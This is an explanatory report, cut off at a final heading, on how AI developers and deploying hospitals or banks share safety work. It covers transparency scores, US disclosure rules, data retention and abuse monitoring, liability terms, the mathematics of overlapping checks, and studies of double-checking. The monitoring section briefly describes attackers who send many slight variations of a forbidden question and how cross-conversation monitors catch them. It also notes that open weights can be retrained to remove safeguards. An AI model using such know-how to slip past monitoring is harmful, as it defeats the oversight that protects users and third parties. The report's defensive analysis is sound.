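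Companies that sell only to other businesses scored much higher. On "upstream" matters, such as training data, these four companies earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may have asked for the information and got it, though four companies are too few to be sure. The index measures only whether a company discloses something, so a high score doesn't mean the disclosure is accurate or the model is good. The researchers scored Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

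Public documentation for AI medical devices is also incomplete, even though their makers have to satisfy a regulator. Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products on sale in Europe. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, and the documents had large gaps on training data and the limits of safe use. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) found that the public summaries of 1,012 devices in the United States averaged 3.3 points out of 17. The regulator may well have seen evidence that the public summaries leave out, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has not.

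Most of these devices are predictive tools for reading scans, so the scores don't apply directly to frontier models. A drafting tool that is never submitted to the regulator has no public summary to score.

### The US rule on "source attributes"

A federal rule known as HTI-1 gave US hospitals a right to some information about the predictive tools in their health-record software. By the end of 2024, vendors of certified software had to supply each tool's *source attributes*, which are facts about how it was made and what it is for. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes including the tool's developer, funding, intended and out-of-scope uses, and training and test data, as well as whether it uses patients' demographic details. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software.

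The rule reached most US hospitals, since more than 96% of them use certified software, according to National Law Review. But it covered only tools that the software vendor supplied. If a hospital bought a sepsis predictor from another company, that company did not have to provide source attributes, even if the predictions appeared inside the vendor's software (C&M Health Law, *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations*, 2024).

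The ONC rule probably covered language models that the software vendor supplied to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. It is less clear whether a tool that drafts discharge summaries supports decisions in this sense, so the rule may not cover it, just as Anthropic's requirement of human review appears not to.

ONC, the government office that wrote the rule, later proposed to cut it back. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the requirements for this information, which ONC calls AI "model cards". ONC argued that the changes would reduce costs, and that some of the criteria duplicated other rules or hindered innovation.

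ONC has since issued the *HTI-5 Final Rule*, which removes and revises certification requirements. If ONC adopted the model-card change as proposed, it applies from the day the rule takes effect, and hospitals that want the same facts afterwards will need to require them by contract. Recent reviews may not reflect these changes. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, still describes HTI-1 as the source of transparency requirements, but its literature search ended in January.

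### What the developer can see

Developers have also been trying to get more information from their customers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, including those who previously had zero data retention. Checks on single requests can miss an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI's head of product policy gave a similar example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), of someone asking about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access.

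Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and worried that competitors would not follow. In August, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across conversations while keeping zero data retention. Anthropic then announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable without data retention until its system was ready. Large customers evidently have some power over what developers can see. It is unclear whether they have also used it to ask for error rates.

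The table gives the companies' published terms in late 2026. Individual contracts can differ.

| Service | Usual retention | Zero retention | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | With OpenAI's approval | OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers after written notice. It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse |
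| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days; Fable and Mythos require 30 days | With Anthropic's approval, but for Fable and Mythos it generally needs the new safeguards | Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years and safety scores for up to seven |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days | Customers must turn off or avoid several features | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default |
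| Claude Fable and OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses for up to 30 days | Depends on the model developer's approval | A customer's existing approval from OpenAI does not carry over |

"Zero" retention therefore has exceptions. Anthropic's *I need to be HIPAA compliant, can I use Claude?* says the company keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask separately about prompts, logs, metadata and safety signals. The exceptions can also be broad. OpenAI's *Your data* describes Safety Retention, under which staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can impose it on a customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

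Google applies separate rules to what it calls "Google Frontier Models", a group that currently contains one version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits. Google keeps logs of the model's use for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Its staff may review flagged prompts from customers on its standard online terms but not, by default, from customers with a master agreement. A large bank is more likely to have such an agreement than a small clinic, so human review may be lightest for the customers with the most activity.

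Cloud hosting adds another company that can hold the data. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says customers must share prompts and responses with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic's page says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software analyzes the data there, but a hospital would want written confirmation. Someone with the right permission must also accept Google's safety addendum once for each project. Unless administrators restrict that permission, an engineer could agree to 30 days of logging without the review board knowing.

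The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, allows a developer to hold patient records but limits what it may do with them. The hospital or its vendor first signs an agreement in which the developer accepts duties to protect the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers who handle patient data are offered encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. The agreement may not cover every feature, and Anthropic warns that a successful API request doesn't prove that a feature is covered. When a hospital says privacy law stops it from sharing drafts with a developer, the obstacle may be its contract or its own policy, both of which it could change.

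### Who reads the warnings

OpenAI's and Anthropic's new monitoring systems both give the customer more of the work. OpenAI's system shows the customer the full alert but shows OpenAI only the alert's category and severity. The customer can share the underlying text to appeal or help an investigation. With Anthropic's system, no one at Anthropic needs to read the text behind an alert. Security teams at regulated firms are now responsible for staffing the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

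This makes sense for a large bank, which has trained staff on duty at all hours and rules about who may see clients' information. It is harder for a small hospital, where an alert on a Friday night might wait until Monday. The developer may also learn less, because a customer that investigates an alert and finds that someone was misusing the model can choose whether to report the details.

Keeping logs longer would do little by itself for a hospital worried about its discharge summaries. A log could contain everything needed to spot a missing medicine, because the prompt includes the patient's notes and the reply includes the draft summary. But the monitoring is for misuse, and none of the published terms describes a check for clinical omissions.

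Feedback buttons are a more direct way to report a bad answer. When someone at a business clicks thumbs-down in one of Anthropic's own products, the company keeps the associated data for five years, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* The data could help the developer find a recurring fault, but it may also contain patient information, so a hospital might reasonably tell staff not to use the button. In a vendor's tool, feedback may go only to the vendor.

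### What the contracts say

Developers' usage policies often require customers to provide human review. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, insurance, law and medicine. They also forbid tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Google has a similar rule for automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights.

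These rules are sensible, but a developer usually can't tell whether customers follow them. API traffic contains the request and the draft, but doesn't show whether a doctor read the draft before signing. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their own users obey its policies. The rules may help a developer show that it forbade a harmful use, and they give the hospital a reason to set up a review, but they are weak evidence that a good review takes place.

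Notice of changes has a similar problem because it goes to the developer's direct customer. Anthropic has generally promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. For the discharge-summary tool, the vendor would receive that notice and might spend several weeks choosing and testing a replacement. The hospital would have only the remaining time to repeat its own tests. Sometimes there may be no useful notice. Anthropic's announcements for Fable include one apologizing that the model had become unavailable and a later one saying that access had returned.

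Standard terms seldom let a customer inspect how a developer tests its models. A large bank may negotiate more access, but most customers have to rely on reports from outside auditors. The usual security reports cover how a company protects data and controls access to its systems, but not whether the model gives correct answers.

Liability terms also leave most of the risk with the customer. Developers commonly limit what they will pay to roughly the customer's fees from the previous 12 months. They usually offer to defend customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright, but not against claims from a patient harmed by a bad summary.

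Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of input and $40 per million of output. If each discharge summary uses 20,000 tokens of notes and 1,000 tokens of output, the model costs 20 cents per summary, or $10,000 a year for a hospital with 50,000 discharges. If the hospital bought the model directly under such a cap, it could recover at most $10,000, and a single malpractice claim could cost far more. In practice the hospital would probably contract with the vendor, whose fees and cap might be higher. But the vendor may be unwilling to accept much more liability than it can pass on to the developer.

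A liability cap in a contract between two companies generally doesn't stop an injured patient from suing either of them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US courts can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. A hospital might face the same argument if it never asked a vendor for test results, since asking takes little effort.

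### Sharing more without sharing everything

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Disclosure could help attackers or reveal training methods that are valuable to competitors. These reasons are much weaker for a list of known errors in medical summaries. Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, but they may also fear that reporting errors will help someone sue them. Several arrangements could overcome some of these obstacles.

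One is *version pinning*, which means using a fixed version of a model until the customer chooses to move. OpenAI offers some models as dated snapshots, such as the version of GPT-5.5 from April 23, 2026. Pinning gives a hospital time to test a replacement, but the vendor has to agree to it, and the developer will eventually retire the old version. The tool's behavior may also change while the model is pinned. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards after release, so the same request could get a different response even if the underlying model had not changed. A hospital should also ask for notice of changes to the safeguards and the vendor's prompt.

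Hospitals could also report how many errors they find without sending any patient text. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to a count so that the published number reveals very little about whether any one patient is included. If one patient can change the count by at most one, a common version adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8.

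Suppose 100 hospitals each find 20 seriously incomplete summaries, as the researchers in Groningen did, and each adds its own noise before reporting. The combined noise has a standard deviation of about 28, less than 2% of the true total of 2,000, so the developer would get a good estimate. But if a rare fault had affected only ten patients across all the hospitals, the noise would hide it. If the hospitals trusted one organization with their exact counts, it could add noise just once to the total, which would reduce the standard deviation to 2.8. The hospitals would also all have to define an incomplete summary in the same way.

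A developer could also show customers its detailed test results if they agreed to keep them confidential. Something like this already happens with security. Anthropic says it designed its new safeguards with more than 100 customers and an organization whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Those discussions were about who stores and reads data, and a group of hospitals could ask for similar discussions about errors. The agreement would need an exception for patient safety, or a hospital that learned of a dangerous fault might be unable to warn others.

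A developer that won't show its evidence to customers could let an independent expert examine it and report the conclusion. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software makers must document their work so that regulators can audit it. They also suggest limiting the liability of AI developers that obtain a safety certificate, as US law limits liability for nuclear accidents. This would give developers a reason to open their records, but it wouldn't reduce the harm, and patients or hospitals could end up paying for losses above the limit. The proposal is mainly about catastrophes, and a certifier looking for those might never test a discharge summary.

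A certificate for a hospital tool would have to specify the model version, the effort setting, the safeguards and the vendor's prompt, and someone would have to review it when any of these changed. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a vendor that always moved to the newest version would have needed three certificates in six months.

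## Theory: when a second check adds safety and when it does not

Suppose a developer's tests miss one fault in ten and a hospital's tests also miss one in ten. If the hospital is no more likely than usual to miss the faults that the developer missed, one fault in a hundred gets past both. But some faults are hard for anyone to find, so the true figure is often much higher.

### Why two checks miss the same faults

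Engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s for a different problem. Aircraft and railway systems sometimes run several programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this can work less well than people hoped. They gave each input a difficulty, θ, which is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two teams work without any contact, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². The average over all inputs is:

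E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average and Var means the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is never negative, so on average the rate at which two programs fail together is at least the product of their individual failure rates. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Multiplying the failure rates of two checks can greatly underestimate how often both fail together. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which an average program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying the rates for two such programs gives a joint failure rate of about 0.003%, but the correct rate is 0.37%, which is 110 times higher.

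Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, then considered teams that use different methods, so that one team may find an input easy when the other finds it hard. The two teams' programs could then fail together even less often than the product of their individual failure probabilities. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to two checks on a single program, which is close to the situation of a developer and a hospital.

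Let *a* be the developer's chance of missing a particular fault and *b* the hospital's chance of missing it. Both vary from fault to fault. Suppose that for any one fault, whether the hospital misses it doesn't depend on whether the developer did. Both then miss it with probability *a* × *b*, and the average over all faults is:

P(both miss) = E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), is the true average minus the product of the two separate averages. It is positive if the two sides tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each is good at finding what the other misses. If the two sides have identical strengths, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

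Suppose that 90% of the faults in a discharge-summary tool are of common types and 10% are of rare types, such as misreadings of one hospital's abbreviations. The developer's tests miss 2% of the common faults and 80% of the rare ones, which is 9.8% of all faults. The table compares four hospitals whose checks also miss about 9.8% overall.

| What the hospital does | Common faults missed | Rare faults missed | Faults that pass both checks |
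|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that are equally good at finding every fault | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0.96% |
| Runs new checks with the developer's strengths and weaknesses | 2% | 80% | 6.4% |
| Runs checks that are best at finding rare faults | 10.7% | 2% | 0.35% |
| Accepts the developer's results | 2% | 80% | 9.8% |

All four hospitals could truthfully report that their checks find about 90% of faults. But about 18 times as many faults reach patients with the second hospital's checks as with the third's. The fourth hospital has a completed test report but has gained no safety.

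### What this means for reusing a vendor's tests

A hospital that runs a vendor's test method on fresh cases does better than one that accepts the vendor's results, because it may catch some faults that the vendor missed by chance. But it will tend to miss the faults that the method is bad at finding. In the example, the second hospital catches only about a third of the faults that got past the developer.

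A hospital could do better by concentrating on what the vendor didn't test or couldn't test well, such as local abbreviations, unusual wards, and notes copied from older ones. This requires knowing what the vendor tested, so the list of test cases may be more useful to a hospital than the score, although vendors are probably more willing to share the score.

Repeating a good method is sometimes better than adding a different one, because the quality of each check also matters. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate their formula with data from students who looked for planted faults in railway-signalling programs, either by reading the code or by running tests. For one program, they calculated that two rounds of code reading would miss 25.3% of faults and two rounds of testing 32.9%, while one round of each would miss 17.9%. But for a hypothetical program with a different mix of faults, two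 rounds of testing would miss slightly fewer than one round of each. A bank with one excellent validation method and one poor one might reasonably use the excellent one twice.

Some faults are ones that neither side examines. Both *a* and *b* are then 1, and improving the existing checks makes no difference. If these make up a proportion *u* of all faults, the total that gets through is:

*u* + (1 − *u*) × P(both miss)

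Suppose that 5% of faults fall into a coverage gap of this kind. Even with the best pair of checks in the table, 5.3% of all faults now get through, compared with 0.35% without the gap, and almost all of them come from the gap. Neither side would see this in its test results, because tests measure performance only on the faults that somebody thought to include.

Counting faults can also be misleading if some do much more damage than others. Littlewood and colleagues repeat their analysis with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail, and one could weight faults by harm to patients in the same way. If the rare faults in the example cause half of the harm, the developer's tests alone leave 41% of the harm. Adding checks with the same strengths as those tests reduces this to 32%, and adding checks that are best at finding rare faults reduces it to 0.9%.

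The algebra applies to frontier models as well as to railway software, but its assumptions may not hold. Hospital staff may look less carefully if they know somebody else has already checked, which would make even the second row of the table too optimistic. The formula also describes an average, so a particular pair of checks could do much better or worse. Nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's faults, and the list would change with each version. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that people have to measure how far failures overlap rather than assume they are independent, which seems at least as important for language models.

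People don't always fix the faults they find, though Littlewood and colleagues assume they do when calculating reliability. A hospital can warn its doctors about a fault or turn off the tool, but it can't retrain the model. If the developer fixes only the faults that its own tests detect, 9.8% of the faults will stay in the model however good the hospital's checks are. Other hospitals that use the model will still be exposed to them.

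### When a rule for one side lets the other do less

The calculations so far treat the quality of the developer's work as fixed. But a developer decides how much to spend on safety, and may spend less if it expects someone else to make up the difference. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this could happen.

Their model has two players: a developer that creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the discharge-summary example, the specialist would be the vendor. The game has four steps:

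1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the technology to a safety level *s*₀, or drops out.
4. The specialist raises the level to *s*₁, or drops out. If either company drops out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so the payoffs are:

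Developer: δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

The constant *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two companies' costs. The table shows what happens if all three constants equal 1, as in the paper's worked examples, and the companies share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer builds to | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
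|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. When the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the specialist must meet that level however safe the product is when it receives it. The developer can therefore spend nothing on safety and still collect half of the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work for a tiny profit, and the final product is slightly less safe than without the rule.

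The fall in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with these values any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by almost a quarter at the bottom of that range. The developer ignores a minimum below 0.375, while a minimum somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer, mostly at the specialist's expense. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists in every game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue, but they prove this only for rules on the specialist. In the table, a rule for the developer alone improves safety, though the developer earns less.

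When both companies face a suitable minimum, both can earn more than they would without regulation. A private agreement would not achieve this, because the specialist would have a reason to break it. Once the developer had built to 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.313, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the investment. A rule that binds both companies solves the problem.

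The result assumes that customers notice safety and pay more for it, that each company knows what the other has done, and that the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly. It also assumes that safety is a single number, so the specialist can replace any work that the developer skips. This last assumption is the least realistic for frontier models, because a vendor can add checks and rewrite its prompt but can hardly replace the developer's work on training data. Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which companies invest in both performance and safety. Weak rules for specialists again backfired in many of their simulations, but safety was still a single number.

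The result gives regulators a reason to ask how developers will respond before they put all the duties on deployers. It does not show that US bank supervisors have made AI less safe by placing most duties on banks. The supervisors' guidance is not an enforceable minimum, and a bank that buys software doesn't share revenue with the developer in the way the model describes.

### When the developer's effort is hidden

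A hospital usually can't see how much the developer has invested, although the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model can. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) examines what happens when the developer's effort is hidden and the user can check the AI's work at a cost.

The user, who could be a doctor, chooses between a safe option that gives them no benefit and a risky one that gives them a benefit of *V*. With probability *q*, the risky option harms somebody else by *H*, which is larger than *V*. If this happens, the user also suffers reputational damage of *d*.

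Before the user decides, an AI system recommends one of the options. With probability *p* the recommendation rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise the system is hallucinating and is right half the time by luck. The user can pay *k* to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. The developer can spend money to increase *p*, but the user can't observe whether it has.

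If the user is liable for the harm, they check and act efficiently, because they bear all the consequences. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because the user can't see the improvement and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the system, but the user may become careless.

One of the paper's illustrations sets *V* at 4, *H* at 20, *q* at 0.3, *d* at 4, *k* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.8. With these values, a liable user checks the system's recommendations to take the risk if the system is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range the user chooses the safe option, and above it they trust the system without checking. If the developer is liable, the user never checks, because their expected reputational loss is at most 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, less than the 4 they gain from the risky option. Users who care more about their reputation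 can behave differently, and may even check too much when the developer is liable.

De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable can be better overall only if checking is worth its cost and the technology is moderately accurate to begin with. Once the technology is accurate enough, making the developer liable is better, because the user's checks add little and the developer still has a reason to improve. This suggests the best rule may change as AI gets better, though not necessarily at the same time for every use, since a hospital should keep checking for longer when the possible harm is greater.

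Better checking by the user can also make the AI less accurate. If the developer is liable for hallucinations and the user catches 80% of them, the developer pays only for the remaining 20%, so it gains only a fifth as much from each improvement in accuracy as it would if nobody checked. The user's checks may still be worth having, but the developer may invest less in accuracy than would be best for both of them.

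These results depend heavily on the developer's effort being hidden. If everyone can see how accurate the system is, the developer can charge more for a better one. Making the user liable then gives both sides the right incentives. This strengthens the case for publishing error rates on tasks such as summarizing patient notes, but the figures would help only if they were accurate and relevant to the buyer's use.

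De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the user has checked. This rule encourages checking, but users may check just to pass on the liability. A hospital could end up with doctors who tick a box on every draft but read few of them. The paper assumes that there is one developer, that both sides can afford to pay for all of the harm, and that they don't shift liability between themselves by contract, although developers' standard terms often do shift it.

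Neither paper tests its model on real companies, so the models can show how a rule might fail but not how likely it is to fail. Still, they suggest that the detection figures above could be too optimistic. Suppose the developer believes that hospitals run thorough checks of their own, and cuts back until its tests miss 20% of common faults and 90% of rare ones. Only 2.1% of faults get through if the hospital is best at finding rare faults, but 27% get through if it simply accepts the developer's results. If the developer had known that nobody else was checking, the figure would have been 9.8%.

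### Many hands

When a fault does reach a patient, it may be hard to tell who was responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in the 1990s as the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that no single person in a software company makes all the decisions about a program. Different groups write different parts, and these often depend on software from other companies. The most visible cause of an accident may be far from the decision that led to it.

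*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) applies the idea to AI systems that several organizations produce and run together, with data flowing between them. It describes an "accountability horizon", a limit on how far along the chain anyone can see. In the discharge-summary example, the hospital and the developer may each see little beyond the vendor.

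A summary could omit a stopped medicine because several ordinary decisions combine. The developer's model sometimes drops details from long files. The vendor's prompt asks for a short summary. The hospital's nurses record stopped medicines in a part of the notes that the tool gives less weight, and the doctor has two minutes to read the draft. Each organization could test its own contribution and find nothing seriously wrong.

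According to a Jotwell review of a paper by Cobbe and colleagues, most proposed rules assume that some organization has enough control over the system to answer for it. The paper challenges this assumption because often no single organization can legitimately answer for the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a company may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact. It recommends dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

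These criteria work fairly well for the missing medicine. The vendor controlled the prompt and could have tested whether shorter summaries left out more medicines. The hospital knew where its nurses recorded the information and how long its doctors had to read each draft. The developer's share depends partly on whether it failed to warn anyone despite knowing that the model dropped such details. But a company could then reduce its share by not looking for faults in its product, so the criterion should probably also cover what it could easily have found out.

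Some researchers want to give each party its own list of duties, while others want to hold the parties jointly accountable. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, favor joint accountability, partly because they think it would discourage scapegoating and encourage the parties to share information. Joint accountability suits faults that arise from an interaction, because no party's own list is likely to include them. For routine work, such as checking a sample of drafts each month, a named owner seems better because a duty shared by everyone is easy to neglect.

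Vague language makes either approach harder. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI in the United States. The interviewees disagreed about what makes a system "agentic", and the researchers argue that this confusion lets developers, deployers and regulators place responsibility elsewhere. For example, a vendor can sell a tool as an independent agent but describe it in the contract as an aid for doctors, leaving the doctor to answer for the tool's mistakes.

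The many-hands argument can become an excuse if every company blames the others. One response is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if nobody can show that it was careless. This may get an injured patient compensated sooner, but it doesn't by itself show which part of the system needs to change. There is also little evidence about how long and complex AI supply chains usually are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have written more about the concept than about which organizations supply which others.

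### Does safety belong to the model or to its use?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that much safety work wrongly assumes a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They see this assumption when developers spend heavily on attacking their own models before release to find weaknesses, when researchers try to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, and when policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

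Suppose somebody asks a model for a convincing letter from a bank that urges customers to confirm their account details. The bank's security team might want it for staff training, and a criminal might want it for fraud. The text could be identical in both cases, so a model can't reliably distinguish them from the request alone. The harm from a mistake can also depend on how the output is used. A small error in a draft summary may do no harm if a doctor has time to correct it, but it could be dangerous if the hospital sends the summary out automatically.

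Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had gone too far, because some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others belong in the wider system or the place where people use it. Deciding where each one should go therefore takes judgment. This seems right, and the disagreement isn't very large. Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly against relying on model tests alone, but they don't show that changes to a model are useless.

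A stronger reply is that only the developer can reduce some dangers. If a model has learned enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, a hospital can block such questions in its own tool, but it can't stop a stranger from asking the same model elsewhere. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, or decide not to release it. A hospital also can't correct a tendency in the model that affects summaries at every hospital, and can protect only its own patients from it.

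However, some dangers that only the developer can reduce do not come from the model itself. For example, when a developer suspends a customer for misuse, it changes who can use the model without changing the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it loses most of that control, because anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Changes to the model are then among the few protections built into every copy, and even these may not last, because users can retrain the model to remove them.

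## Experiments on double checking and shared errors

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment in which an AI developer and a hospital or bank check the same system while researchers count the faults that both miss. Hussein and colleagues listed recommendations that at least two published articles supported, which shows that people agree with them but not that they work.

The closest evidence comes from studies of people who monitor machines, nurses who check each other's work, programmers who separately write the same program, and language models that answer the same questions.

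### When two people share a check

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some did the cross-checking alone and others shared it with a partner. Partners who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even together, they did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and having a second person helped.

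Psychologists call this loss of effort *social loafing*. If one person finds 80% of failures, two people who work equally hard and whose misses are unrelated would find 96% between them. If each does 25% worse, each finds 60% and together they find 84%, so most of the benefit of adding a second person disappears. A hospital and a developer may be in a similar position if nobody will ever learn which of them missed a fault. But they are organizations with reputations and legal duties, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

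A hospital usually checks a tool after the developer has finished. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this kind of sequence with 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected, with red marks on the defects. The researchers had actually prepared the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but after that five defects were left unmarked. People who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, compared with 4.2 for people who worked alone.

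Both groups spent about the same time on each board, looked at about the same area and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that people working with the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention. If so, a hospital can't tell from how long a draft stays open on the screen whether a doctor is reviewing it properly.

The evidence for this is fairly weak because it depends on five defects and a small group of students. The reported p-value of 0.029 also seems to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only worse performance with the robot. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

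Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products, one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less often and missed more defects than people who checked alone. Hospitals may likewise check a model less carefully as it improves, which would make the remaining faults harder to find.

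### Independent and primed checks

In an *independent check*, the second person works out the answer without knowing the first person's. In a *primed check*, the second person starts from the first answer, or from other information that could influence them, and decides whether to accept it.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for only 1%, or 36 doses. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

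Where the policy required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is possible. Where checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do one. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

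This was an observational study, so the nurses who chose to check may have differed from those who didn't, or may have had a particular reason to be careful. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because it included so few. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors more than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether nurses followed the rules for independent checks.

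Simulations can show whether a double check catches a known error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff had made 29 errors by the time of the double check, and all 29 later reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and still accepted it. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes an exercise with deliberate hazards, in which participants typically found or avoided six of eight problems but performed only one of the seven parts of the double check. A signature may therefore be weak evidence of a check's quality. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't mean the check was independent.

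Most human reviewers of AI are primed by what they read first. A doctor who edits a draft discharge summary starts from the model's answer, and a committee that first reads a vendor's test report may adopt the vendor's view of what could go wrong. A clinician could make the check independent by using the patient's record to list every medicine that had changed before opening the draft. This would take too long to do for every patient, but a hospital could do it for a random sample.

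### Separate teams that write the same bugs

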